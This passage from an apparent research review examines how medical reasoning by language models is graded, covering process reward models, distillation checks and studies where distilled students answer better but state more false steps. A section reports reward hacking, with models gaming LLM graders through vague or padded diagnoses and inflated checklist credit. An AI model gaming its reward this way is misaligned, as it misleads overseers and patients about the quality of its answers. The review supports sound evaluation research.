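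Aali and colleagues also report that GPT-4o was statistically non-inferior to a single physician. They tested this on 90 texts that several physicians had rated, treating the majority rating as correct. With 95% confidence, GPT-4o's F1 score was no more than 5 points below that of one randomly chosen physician. They did not run this test on MedVAL-4B.

MedVAL mainly checks a text against its source, so it tests summaries better than it tests reasoning. In the invented embolism case, the false rule about the ECG does not contradict the patient's record, so a check against the record alone could miss it.

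### A successor with physician-reviewed labels

In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) present the strongest successor to Med-PRM found for 2026. They collected correct reasoning for 13,370 medical questions and had language models insert errors of 14 types, such as an altered dose or a missing safety check. Eighty-six physicians reviewed the results. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter grader, based on Qwen3-8B, on 6,870 of the questions and tested it on the other 6,500. The table shows results on the texts with inserted errors. The overall score is the average of the F1 scores for wrong steps and correct steps.

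| Grader | Wrong steps detected | Correct steps accepted | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues' grader | 76% | 95% | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 79% | 74% | 75.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 83% | 69% | 73.7 |
| Med-PRM | 84% | 40% | 56.1 |

Med-PRM finds most errors only because it rejects most steps. The comparison favours the new grader because it trained on errors made the same way as the test errors. The new grader still detected only 53% of steps with a missing prerequisite, such as recommending a contrast scan without checking kidney function, and 69% of steps with a missing safety check. It detected 98% of numerical errors.

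Physician review of the training labels improved the grader. When trained on unreviewed labels, it detected 70% of wrong steps instead of 77% (averaged over three runs) and raised false alarms on 6% of error-free texts instead of 2%.

The labels reflect physicians' independent judgment less than the size of the panel suggests. Two physicians separately reviewed 1,000 cases and agreed well (kappa = 0.69), but both started from the same proposed labels, which they could accept unchanged. The team also adopted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and dropped 1,600 cases without that support. This probably removed many cases in which physicians and models disagree, which would have been the most informative.

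Zheng and colleagues also replaced each question with an unrelated one and left the reasoning unchanged. About 97% of the grader's step labels stayed the same. Some labels should stay the same, since a false statement about a drug is false for every patient. But the figure was also 97% for steps that were wrong because they did not suit the patient, such as an adult dose for a child. The grader seems to judge steps largely by their wording and the surrounding text, and to make little use of the case.

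### Picking answers and judging steps

Most of the evidence for Med-PRM concerns final answers. A model writes 64 solutions to a question, and the grader picks the one it scores highest. The usual comparison is a majority vote, which takes the most common answer without a grader. Zheng and colleagues ran the same kind of test with the same three answering models. The table gives accuracy on MedQA questions with four options.

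| Answering model | Vote, Med-PRM study | Med-PRM's pick | Vote, MedPRMBench study | New grader's pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.9% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% |
| UltraMedical-8B | 75.6% | 76.4% | 78.0% | 78.8% |
| Meerkat-8B | 76.0% | 80.0% | 75.8% | 70.1% |

Med-PRM beat the vote with all three models. The new grader lost to the vote with two of them, and in five of six settings counting a second benchmark. It is far better, however, at labelling steps on its own test. Using its scores to weight the vote worked better, raising accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 points, but only one of the six gains was statistically significant. Weighting also worked better for Med-PRM and took Meerkat-8B to 80.4%.

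A grader can pick answers well without judging steps well, because picking only requires scores that tend to be higher when the final answer is right. For example, a grader could give every step 0.99 except the last, which it scores by recognising the correct option. Under the minimum rule, it would pick perfectly but never find an error in the reasoning behind a correct answer. A grader can also reject far too many sound steps and still pick well if it gives even lower scores to texts with wrong answers.

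Med-PRM's training may have pushed it in this direction, because Gemini was instructed to score an explanation 0 when it did not match the known answer. Outside medicine, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) found that a checker that looked only at outcomes ranked faithful explanations above unfaithful ones no more often than chance.

A model that grades individual steps accurately can still select the wrong answer. If answers are ranked by their lowest-scoring step and the model correctly rejects the false ECG rule, the embolism answer may rank below one with the wrong diagnosis but no obviously false step.

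Yun and colleagues compared Gemini's step labels with experts' labels for 180 steps from solutions to six training questions. Two senior medical students labelled the steps, and a physician settled their disagreements. The correlation between Gemini's labels and the experts' was 0.74 for the three easier questions and 0.71 for the three harder ones, where labels from the older completion method reached only 0.31 to 0.34. This supports using Gemini as the teacher, but it is weak evidence of how well the trained grader works, because the grader doesn't have the correct answer that Gemini could see.

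### Errors inherited from the teacher

If Gemini marks as correct the rule that a normal ST segment excludes a heart attack, the loss pushes the grader to do the same. Training can average out a teacher's random errors, since the same kind of step will usually have the right label elsewhere, but it can't correct an error that the teacher makes every time. *C-MIG* (2026) likewise describes rewards that depend on a strong teacher as "bounded by the teacher's own competence."

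The MedVAL results fit this. Qwen3-4B's F1 rose by only half a point when it learned from its own filtered labels and by 10 points when it learned from GPT-4o's, and even then it stayed below GPT-4o's score without this training. A filter based on GPT-4o agreeing with itself will also keep errors that GPT-4o makes consistently.

Such errors are hard to notice after training. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most medical graders return a score with little or no justification. A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by using a stronger general model as the grader, though this costs more. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) compared several graders as sources of training rewards for medical questions with images. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini gave better average results than Med-PRM, which reads only text.

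### Training a model against a grader

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the grader has a weakness, the model will tend to learn to exploit it, so the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not. Researchers call this reward hacking, and there is now direct evidence of it in medicine.

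*Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) describes medical models that collected the reward in crude ways, by giving an answer with no reasoning before it or by using odd formats. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list possible diagnoses and used a larger model to check the list. The trained model began adding rare diseases to every case, or giving diagnoses so vague that they matched many diseases. The team then penalized diagnoses that contradicted the facts of the case or also matched most of the known wrong diagnoses.

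The closest evidence for step graders comes from *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026), which trained models on medical exam questions with step scores as the reward. When the reward was the average step score, it climbed to nearly 1.0 while accuracy fell. Using the minimum step score blocked this way of raising the reward, because a text can't score higher than its worst step. However, the minimum does not help if the grader approves a false step.

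Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical prompts and rewarded it for meeting a checklist. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, which is also the judge in MedThink-Bench. At regular intervals, a panel of three stronger models reviewed the checklist items that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited. All three models rejected the credit for 39% of these items early in training and 65% by the end. GPT-4o-mini's typical mistakes were crediting a two-part item when the answer met only half of it, or crediting something the answer only implied.

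With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%. But the checklist could still be exploited, because about 90% of its weight rewarded including something and only 9% rewarded avoiding errors or other faults. Panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when they used the checklist, but preferred the untrained model's on 78% when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less factually correct.

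These judges were general models that graded whole answers, and no physician compared the answers before and after training. The result still points to a risk in training against a distilled grader. GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the panel on 83% of checklist items before training began, so a grader that is accurate on ordinary texts can be less accurate on texts from a model trained to score well on it.

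## Using a student model to test the reasoning

The distillation check is based on the idea that a model trained on faulty medical reasoning should make mistakes. Suppose a developer trains a small model on thousands of explanations, many of which contain the false rule from the invented case that an ECG without ST elevation excludes a heart attack. The small model should then fail exam questions that depend on ordering a troponin test. It should do better if the explanations recommend the test. Gao and colleagues, who applied the check to Med-CoReasoner, argue that a model trained on reasoning with valid medical knowledge and logic should perform better.

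The check needs neither physicians nor reference reasoning, so it can cover tens of thousands of texts. A valid line of reasoning can also score well even if no clinician wrote it down in advance. Because nobody rates the texts, sounding convincing does not directly raise a text's score.

### The score and what it depends on

*Tailoring the Curriculum* (2026), a general study of distillation, writes the test performance of a student S after training on a dataset D as P_S(D). In this notation, the check compares reasoning A with reasoning B as follows:

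score = P_S(A) − P_S(B)

A comparison of two sets of reasoning, A and B, must use the same student model, the same questions and the same amount of training. If the student answers 65% of the test questions correctly after training on A and 62% after training on B, A scores +3 percentage points.

The meaning of the score depends on B. If B contains only questions and answers, the score shows whether the reasons help the student. If B contains other reasons, the score shows which set teaches this student better, but both sets could still be poor. Because the score applies to a whole set of texts, a dangerous rule that appears in ten texts out of 20,000 will hardly change it, and the check can't identify those ten.

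The choice of student can change which teacher's reasoning appears better. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, had 11 teachers write reasoning for the same 5,000 mathematics problems and trained five students on each teacher's texts. Qwen-3-14B scored 2.5 points higher when trained on reasoning from the very large DeepSeek-R1 than on reasoning from the much smaller Qwen-3-8B, but Qwen-2.5-7B scored 4.7 points lower.

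Yang and colleagues could largely predict how well a student would perform after training on a teacher's text, without checking any mathematics. For each word or word fragment in the text, they calculated how improbable it was for the student and how many alternatives the student gave a higher probability. The best teaching texts used words that were improbable but still ranked near the top of the student's list. A ratio of these two quantities had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the students' later performance, although it doesn't measure whether any step is true. All the teachers were fairly capable, so their texts may have differed more in style than in correctness. Even so, a student's good score can mean that the reasoning suits that student, and not necessarily that it is correct.

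*Beyond Imitation* (2026) measures this fit for one solution at a time by giving the student part of a correct solution and counting how often it successfully completes the rest. Other developers use a student's success at predicting answers to improve or select explanations, according to *Beyond the Answer* (2026). This makes the score a training target, with the same risk of reward hacking as any other automatic grader.

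### Two earlier tests of explanations

The check comes from research on explaining classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) compares an explanation to the reasons a university gives for its admissions decisions. An applicant can study past applications and their outcomes to predict future decisions. If the university also gives its reasons, their value is how much they improve the applicant's predictions. A generic reason, such as the large number of applications, has no value because it doesn't help predict the next decision.

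In the experiments, the student was usually a small language model and an explanation was a set of highlighted words. One student trained on the teacher's decisions alone and another on the same decisions with explanations:

value = agreement with the teacher after training with explanations − agreement after training without them

Neither student received explanations during the test. The formula counts agreement with the teacher, so a student gets credit for reproducing the teacher's mistakes.

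The results depended on how the student used the explanations. In one experiment, people labelled film reviews as positive or negative and highlighted the passages that supported their decision. With 600 training reviews, steering the student's attention towards the highlights raised its agreement with the labels from 75.5% to 81.5%. Training the student to predict the highlights as a second task lowered agreement slightly, to 75.2%. The gain from steering attention fell from 6.0 points to 2.9 when the student had 1,200 training reviews. The measured value of an explanation therefore depends on the training method and the amount of training data, as well as on the student.

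In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) gave the student the model's explanation during the test. The student, called a simulator, uses the question and the explanation to predict the model's answer. This makes success too easy, because an explanation such as "the symptoms fit an embolism" gives the answer away. Hase and colleagues call this leakage. They estimated that explanations written by people leaked the answer about 85% of the time on one set of questions and 97% on another. They did not consider this a fault, since an explanation normally names its conclusion.

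To correct for leakage, they first test whether the simulator can predict the answer from the explanation alone. If it can, the explanation leaks. They then calculate how much the explanation improves predictions over the question alone, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and average the two gains:

adjusted score = (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations) / 2

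Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak. In those 80 cases, the explanations raise the student's correct predictions from 60 to 80, a gain of 25 percentage points. In the other 20, correct predictions fall from 10 to 9, a loss of 5 points. The overall gain is 19 points, but the adjusted score is (25 − 5) / 2 = 10 because it weights the two groups equally, regardless of their size.

The adjustment can change which explanations look best. On a set of commonsense questions, the simulator predicted 92% of answers when given one model's explanations and 90% when given explanations written by people. After the adjustment, the human explanations scored 14.7 points and the model's scored about zero (−1.3). Crowd workers' ratings did not follow the adjusted scores. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer, so leakage seems to make an explanation more plausible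 to readers.

If the student reads an explanation during the test, it can copy the answer from it, so the score needs to be corrected for this. A student that only trains on explanations has nothing to copy during the test. A training explanation that merely restates the answer adds little, because the answer is already in the student's training data.

Med-CoReasoner's student models saw the reasoning only during training, so it could not leak answers to them during the test. But Gao and colleagues compared the students' answers with an answer key, whereas Pruthi and colleagues compared their students' answers with the teacher's decisions. Reasoning can raise students' exam accuracy even if it misrepresents how the teacher chose its answer, so scoring students against an answer key can't establish that the reasoning is faithful.

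### How Med-CoReasoner writes its reasoning

Med-CoReasoner merges two lists of concepts, one from its English reasoning and one from its reasoning in the local language. Each list follows the order of the reasoning and has short entries such as "severe frostbite", "dry gangrene" and "cellulitis". The prompt forbids entries that reveal an answer option.

The merged list is built on the English list. A separate program measures how close each local concept is in meaning to the English ones. If the similarity to the closest English concept exceeds 0.5, the system inserts the local concept next to it. Otherwise, it leaves the local concept out, which seems to work against the aim of preserving regional knowledge.

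The system searches a reference work, the MSD Manuals, in both languages. The final prompt instructs the model to treat the merged list as a draft, correct it against the retrieved passages and write clear reasoning without mentioning the list. Only this last text goes into the training data, so the students learn from a polished account rather than a record of the earlier stages.

With GPT-5.1 as the underlying model, the system raised average accuracy across eight languages from 84.1% to 88.6% on one set of medical questions and from 71.4% to 77.4% on a harder set. The distillation experiment was meant to show that the system also improved the reasoning.

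### The distillation experiment

The experiment used MMedBench, a collection of medical exam questions in Chinese, English, French, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. Qiu, Wu and colleagues built it from existing exams (*Towards building multilingual language model for medicine*, 2024). They gave GPT-4 the correct option for each question and had it write a rationale of about 100 words.

Annotators checked 200 test-question rationales in each language and passed 94.7% of them. A rationale passed if it matched the correct answer and gave some logic for it, which is a lower standard than sound reasoning. Nobody checked the rationales for the about 45,000 training questions.

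Gao and colleagues object that these rationales are retrospective. A writer who knows the answer can justify it without showing any of the uncertainty or the weighing of alternatives that a doctor goes through. They therefore replaced the rationales in four steps:

1. They took 10,000 training questions each in Chinese and English and all the questions in the other four languages.
2. Med-CoReasoner, running on GPT-5-mini, answered each question without being told the answer.
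3. They kept only the items with a correct final answer, which left 24,468.
4. They trained three student models on the original set and, separately, on the new one, and tested both versions on MMedBench's test questions.

The students were Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, which the paper calls Qwen3-14B in the text and Qwen2.5-14B in the results. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed when the new reasoning replaced the old. These figures come from subtracting the published accuracies, because three of the differences printed in the paper are wrong. The largest error is in Gemma's Spanish gain, which the paper gives as 3.48 points instead of 0.55.

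| Student | Chinese | English | French | Japanese | Russian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | −3.7 | −0.1 | +5.1 | +7.0 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −2.7 | +0.7 | +6.9 | +8.0 | +0.8 | +2.0 |
| Qwen, 14B | −1.6 | +4.3 | +7.9 | +2.0 | +0.4 | +3.6 |

The published averages rose by 1.9, 2.8 and 2.9 points, but simple means of the six languages would have risen by 1.7, 2.6 and 2.8.

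French scores improved by at least 5 points with every student. Gao and colleagues note that some French questions have several correct options, so answering them requires telling the options apart carefully. Two of the students made similar gains in Japanese, but that test has only 199 questions. The three students' gains amount to 14, 16 and 4 more correct answers, and some of this could be luck.

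The experiment had no student trained on answers alone, so it can't show how much either set of reasons contributed. Qiu and colleagues had already compared training on answers alone with training on answers plus the original rationales, using other students. Adding the rationales raised average accuracy by 2.3, 2.4 and 4.1 points. Their comparison is cleaner in one respect, because both conditions used the same questions and answers. It also shows that short, retrospective and mostly unchecked rationales can pass a distillation check.

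### What else differed between the training sets

The formula assumes that only the reasoning differs, but several other things changed at the same time.

| | Original set | New set |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | GPT-4 | GPT-5-mini |
| Correct answer given to the teacher | Yes | No |
| Passages from a medical reference | No | Yes |
| Filter for correct answers | No | Yes |
| Training questions | About 45,000 | 24,468 |
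| Chinese share of questions | 61% | 35% |
| Length requested | 100 words | No limit |

The change of teacher alone could explain the gains. GPT-5-mini is newer than GPT-4 and might have written better training texts without any translation or merging of concepts. The reference passages are another possible cause. If a passage states the right treatment for a disease, a student model can learn that fact from the text even if the surrounding argument is weak.

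The filter for correct answers also changed which questions the student models were trained on. It removed about 5% of the sampled English questions but 26% of the French ones. Some of the discarded questions probably had an ambiguous or wrong answer key. In the original set, GPT-4 had to generate a justification for the keyed answer to every question, including any with a wrong key.

The filter is a weak check on the reasoning. In a separate test on French questions, Gao and colleagues deliberately paired ten local concepts with the wrong English ones in the merged list, and the system's accuracy fell only from 77.4% to 75.5%. They treat this as evidence of robustness, but it also means that a text built on a list with some wrong pairings can end with the right answer and stay in the training data.

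Gao and colleagues attribute the Chinese losses to their sampling, which is plausible because the new set has 8,627 Chinese questions and the original has 27,400. They could have tested this by training a student on the original rationales for the same 8,627 questions. The sampling may also have helped the other five languages, since they would have made up a larger share of the training if each student learned all six languages together.

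The style of the solutions matters even when the questions are identical. In *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small mathematics model on several sets of solutions to the same set of about 34,000 problems. The table shows three of the solution sets, with each set's score from a grading model and the student's accuracy after two kinds of training.

| Solutions | Grader's score | Accuracy, adjusted training | Accuracy, ordinary training |
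|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own correct solutions | 1.47 | 37.1% | 22.7% |
| The same solutions, corrected by GPT-5.2 | 1.70 | 34.1% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.2's own solutions | 1.88 | 30.0% | 23.3% |

Qian and colleagues emphasise the adjusted training, where accuracy falls as the grader's score rises. This method gives less weight to words the student finds improbable, so it may favour the student's own writing. With ordinary training, GPT-5.2's own solutions did slightly better than the student's. But GPT-5.2's corrections made the solutions less useful under both methods. Although instructed to change as little as possible, GPT-5.2 also altered the notation, for example by removing the spaces around mathematical symbols. When another model corrected the logic but kept the student's style, the student's performance recovered.

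A further limitation is that the check judges the teacher's reasoning by the student's final answers, even though it is meant to look beyond final answers. A student can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, just as its teacher can. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022), an early distillation study, found that when small students answered correctly on two difficult sets of mathematics questions, they were usually right only by chance. In medicine, *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) found that students' accuracy and step error rate can rise together.

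### Control arms that would isolate the reasoning

A better experiment would train copies of the same student model on a series of datasets, or arms, each differing from the previous one in only one way. Every arm would use the same questions, and every copy would train on the same total amount of text.

| Training texts | What the comparison with the row above tests |
|---|---|
| Answers only | |
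| Original GPT-4 rationales | Whether any reasons help |
| GPT-5-mini's rationales, written with the correct answer in view | The newer teacher |
| GPT-5-mini's reasoning, written without the answer | Retrospective or forward reasoning |
| The same, with reference passages | The added medical facts |
| Full Med-CoReasoner reasoning | The use of two languages |
| Full reasoning with planted errors | Soundness |

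Suppose the original rationales give 62%, GPT-5-mini's retrospective rationales 64.5% and the full system 65%. Most of the 3-point gain would then come from the newer teacher, and only half a point from everything Med-CoReasoner adds. The published experiment can't distinguish this case from one in which the two-language reasoning produces the whole gain.

The test would have to use only questions that every arm writing forward reasoning answers correctly, or the filter would again give each arm different questions. This would exclude many hard questions, so the researchers should also report results without the filter. To control for style, one model could rewrite all the texts to a similar length and format. Someone would have to check a sample of the rewrites, because rewriting can correct a mistake or introduce one.

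The arm with planted errors tests whether the check can detect faulty reasoning. The researchers would insert a false step into, say, a third of the texts and leave the wording and final answer otherwise unchanged. Physicians would confirm that the steps were false. If the student did just as well after training on these texts, the check would not detect that kind of error, and a good score for Med-CoReasoner would be weak evidence that its reasoning is sound. If accuracy fell steadily as the share of faulty texts increased, that would directly support the check's central assumption.

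Each arm would need several students and repeated training runs. Yang and colleagues had every teacher write its reasoning three times, trained each student separately on each version and averaged the results. Physicians should also read some of what the students write during the test, because a student can learn the false rule about the ECG and still answer every exam question correctly if none depends on that rule.

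## Does a better student mean sounder reasoning?

The distillation check relies on the assumption that faulty reasoning produces a worse student. Several teams have tested this outside medicine by deliberately damaging the training texts and measuring the student's accuracy. A medical study instead started with a student model whose exam scores had improved and checked its reasoning.

### Training on damaged reasoning

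Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, trained three student models, all very small by today's standards (GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B), on commonsense multiple-choice questions with rationales from a larger model. One question is whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can probably throw a baseball faster, and the rationale is that bodybuilders are usually stronger. The researchers placed the rationale before or after the answer, and in some runs they shuffled its words. The table averages their published results over the three students and three question sets.

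| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.9% |
| Rationale, then answer | 69.9% |
| Answer, then rationale | 73.2% |
| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 32.7% |
| Answer, then shuffled rationale | 72.0% |

When the answer came first, the student could answer without writing a rationale, so the rationale could help only during training. Shuffling the rationale's words in this format lowered accuracy by about one point, and a small selection of the most influential words worked as well as the full text. When the rationale came first, the student had to write one before every answer. Training on shuffled rationales presumably taught it to write scrambled ones, and its accuracy fell to half of what it had achieved when trained on answers alone. A distillation check would therefore reject the shuffled rationales in the rationale-first format but score them 7 points above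 answers alone in the answer-first format.

Shuffled rationales still contain the right words, so this experiment doesn't show what happens when a student learns from false statements. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested that in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, using questions paired with a passage containing the answer. In one example, the passage lists a man's past jobs with dates, and the question asks who else employed him while he worked at Haigazian University. A correct trace identifies the question type (one event during another) and quotes the relevant fact, that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. For the incorrect traces, the researchers substituted the wrong question type and an irrelevant fact but kept the correct answer.

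| Test | Student | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA (events that overlap in time) | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO QA (web search questions) | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI QA (simple logic puzzles) | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
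| | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Correct traces did better than incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons, by 3 to 8 points, and worse in the other three, once by 11 points. These results support Bhambri and colleagues' conclusion that correct traces do not reliably produce better answers. They don't support the stronger claim that correctness makes no difference, since it helped both students on MARCO QA and the largest student on CoTemp QA. Correct traces also did worse than answers alone in five of the seven comparisons, so the students often gained little from any kind of reasoning on these tasks.

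After training on incorrect traces, the students reproduced the mismatch. On the museum question, Llama-3.2-1B cited a job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959 but answered with the museum. A check that scored only the answer would count this as a success.

Teams working on mathematics have also trained students on reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), students learned more from such texts than from solutions written by people. The paper suggests that this is because model-written text is closer to what the student would write itself, and because a text with a wrong final answer can still contain many valid steps. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared a student trained on about 1,000 reasoning texts with one trained on only the 421 that reached the correct answer. The student trained on the full set did better, scoring 50.0% against 43.3% on a 2025 American mathematics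 competition. But the full set was more than twice as large, and the filter had removed many long attempts at hard problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wrong answers.

Damaged reasoning in the training data can lower a student's score. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained a student to carry out tasks on websites. The student completed 41.5% of the test tasks after training with full reasoning and 33.6% after training with none. When the researchers cut each block of reasoning off after 500 characters, about half its average length, the figure was 31.0%, and after 250 characters it was 26.8%. Truncated reasoning was worse than none, probably because the student learned to stop its reasoning partway through.

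Across these experiments, students' performance fell most when the damage made the text incoherent and they had to write text like it before acting or answering. False statements in well-formed text had a much less consistent effect. The false statements that matter most in medicine tend to be well-formed. For example, the invented rule that a normal ST segment excludes a heart attack is a fluent, complete sentence that fits its place in the argument.

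### Better answers with more false steps

*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* examined how a student model reasons about medical questions after apparently successful distillation. The researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2 write step-by-step solutions to MedQA training questions, kept those with correct answers, and trained Qwen3-8B on them. For each of the 1,273 test questions, they collected one reasoning text each from the student before training, the student after training, and the teacher.

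A program split every text into steps, and a model judge, Kimi-K2.6, labelled each step as correct, wrong or uncertain. The judge received the question, the answer key and one step at a time, so a persuasive overall argument could not affect its labels. It was instructed to ignore tone and confidence and consider only whether the medical content was wrong. The last two rows of the table are the published step counts divided by the number of questions.

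| | Student before training | Student after training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one answer per question | 72.9% | 76.3% | |
| Accuracy, majority vote of 64 answers | 74.7% | 84.4% | |
| Step error rate | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| Wrong steps per text | 2.4 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| Correct steps per text | 5.6 | 3.2 | 4.5 |

The student's confidence also matched its accuracy better after training. The distillation had worked by the usual measures, but half of the steps the judge labeled were now wrong. The error rate rose because the trained student made about a third more false statements per text and far fewer correct ones.

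Selecting only texts with correct answers still leaves many wrong steps. In the 784 cases where the student reached the right answer both before and after training, its step error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. Wrong steps increased from 1.8 to 2.3 per text, and correct steps fell from 6.2 to 3.8. Developers often use a correct final answer as the filter for training data, as Gao and colleagues did with Med-CoReasoner. If someone used the trained student's texts to teach another model, this filter would let many wrong steps through.

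The increase was largest in steps that propose or compare diagnoses, where the error rate went from 31.1% to 61.8%. Part of this increase probably arose because the judge had the answer key, which may have led it to mark reasonable alternative diagnoses as false. Without the key, the error rate for these steps rose only from 33.2% to 43.3%, and the difference within questions was no longer statistically significant.

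### How much of the increase is real

The researchers tested whether the judge was reacting to writing style rather than false statements. The student often wrote numbered lists before training and smoother prose afterward. For 500 questions, they had Kimi-K2.6 rewrite the lists as prose and the prose as outlines, then judge the rewritten steps. The error rates for these steps were 26.1% before training and 47.7% after, so the change in style does not explain the gap. The same model rewrote the steps, checked that the meaning had survived and graded the result, so this control is less independent than it could be.

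Hiding the answer key left most of the overall gap (28.8% before training, 46.2% after). Splitting all the texts into chunks of equal word count also left most of it, but raised the rates to 59.1% and 77.3% because a longer chunk is more likely to contain an error. The difference between two sets of texts split in the same way is therefore more informative than either rate.

Two other judges found smaller increases. The error rate rose from 9.7% to 17.3% with GLM-4-32B as judge, and from 18.2% to 26.0% with Hunyuan-A13B. Agreement between these two judges was only moderate (kappa = 0.43), and each left more than half of the steps uncertain. If all those uncertain steps were in fact correct, the increases would shrink to 1.6 and 0.25 percentage points. These results therefore support the direction of the increase but are weak evidence of its size. Kimi-K2.6 left about 9% of steps uncertain,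 and the increase it found stays at 18 percentage points whether those steps are counted as correct or wrong.

A clinical expert also labelled 150 steps without knowing which model had written them. After adjustment for how the team sampled the steps, the expert's labels gave error rates of 27.4% for the student before training, 40.7% after training and 2.4% for the teacher. The judge's error rates fell in the same order. However, even with 50 randomly chosen steps from each source, a gap of 13 points would have a margin of error of about 18 points, so the expert's labels alone can't establish that training made the student worse. They are stronger evidence that the teacher's reasoning was sounder than the student's. They also suggest that Kimi-K2.6 was too strict, at least with the teacher's steps, of which it marked 17.3% as wrong.

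The controls rule out the simplest alternative explanations, so there is good evidence that the student's reasoning got worse. The exact rates are much less certain, and 50.3% is not a reliable estimate of the share of false statements in distilled medical models.

### How the answers improved

The researchers found that most of the gain in accuracy came from questions the student could already almost answer. For each question, they counted how often each option appeared among the student's 64 answers before training. The correct option ranked second on 196 questions, and training moved it to first on 123 of them. On the 48 questions where none of the 64 answers had been correct, training produced a correct majority only seven times.

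A small shift can change the outcome of such a vote. Suppose the student answers the invented question about the breathless woman 64 times and chooses heart attack 33 times, pulmonary embolism 27 times and something else four times. The majority answer, heart attack, is wrong. If training moves seven of those votes to embolism, the majority answer becomes correct. Across the whole test, the average share of correct answers among the 64 rose by only 4.7 points, but the accuracy of the majority vote rose by 9.7 points.

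Scoring against the answer key tests few of the claims in a medical explanation, because many can be false without changing the chosen option. The researchers propose that the student learns the form of the teacher's explanations without the knowledge to fill it in. For example, a student may learn that a good answer excludes each competing diagnosis with a specific finding. It will then write such exclusions even when it hasn't learned which finding excludes which diagnosis. This can produce statements like the false rule about the ECG.

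The shift in votes is well documented, but this explanation for the false steps is still a hypothesis. In its favour, the step error rate rose even on questions where the correct option had the most votes from the start, so the false steps did not come only from hard questions that the student had newly learned to answer.

Another possible explanation is that training taught the student to choose an answer immediately and then justify it. The researchers tested this by cutting the student's reasoning off at various points, adding the words "The answer is (" and measuring the probability of each option. Before any reasoning, the option that the student would eventually choose had an average probability of 0.75 in the original model and 0.64 in the trained one. The trained student also settled on its final option slightly later, and the probability of that option dipped further along the way.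 If training had taught the student to answer first, these differences should have gone the other way. These results do not show that the written steps caused the answer, and a probability of 0.64 before the first step means that the student often leaned towards its answer from the beginning.

After training, the student's error rate was much higher, but it used words such as "may" and "likely" about as often as before, so its wording would give readers little warning of the change. Within a text, these words were a useful sign of error both before and after training, since steps that contained them were about 24 points more likely to be wrong.

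### When accuracy and soundness separate

The researchers repeated the audit with other students and tests. Most rows in the table use one text for each of 500 questions. MedBullets, a set of difficult clinical cases, splits the texts differently, so its error rates are not comparable with the others.

| Student and test | Accuracy before → after | Step error rate before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 71.6% → 76.6% | 31.0% → 50.1% |
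| Qwen3-14B, MedQA | 74.6% → 80.8% | 31.5% → 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, MedQA | 81.8% → 84.2% | 22.8% → 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 66.8% → 73.6% | 31.2% → 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B, MedQA | 48.6% → 67.6% | 56.5% → 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, MedMCQA (Indian medical exams) | 59.6% → 59.4% | 32.2% → 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, MedBullets | 53.4% → 57.4% | 65.5% → 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge (school science) | 92.6% → 94.6% | 9.2% → 8.6% |

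Four of the five students made more reasoning errors on MedQA after training, though the increase was much smaller for the two larger Qwen models. On MedMCQA, the trained student's reasoning got worse and its answers did not improve, so the added errors are not simply a trade-off for higher accuracy.

Mistral-7B, the weakest student at the start, was the only one whose answers and reasoning both improved with training. The researchers think that a student this weak still learns basic medical knowledge from the teacher's texts, whereas a stronger student mostly learns to sound like an expert. But the judge marked 14.9% of Mistral's steps as uncertain after training, compared with 0.1% before. If all the uncertain steps were wrong, its error rate would not have improved (56.5% before training, 56.7% after).

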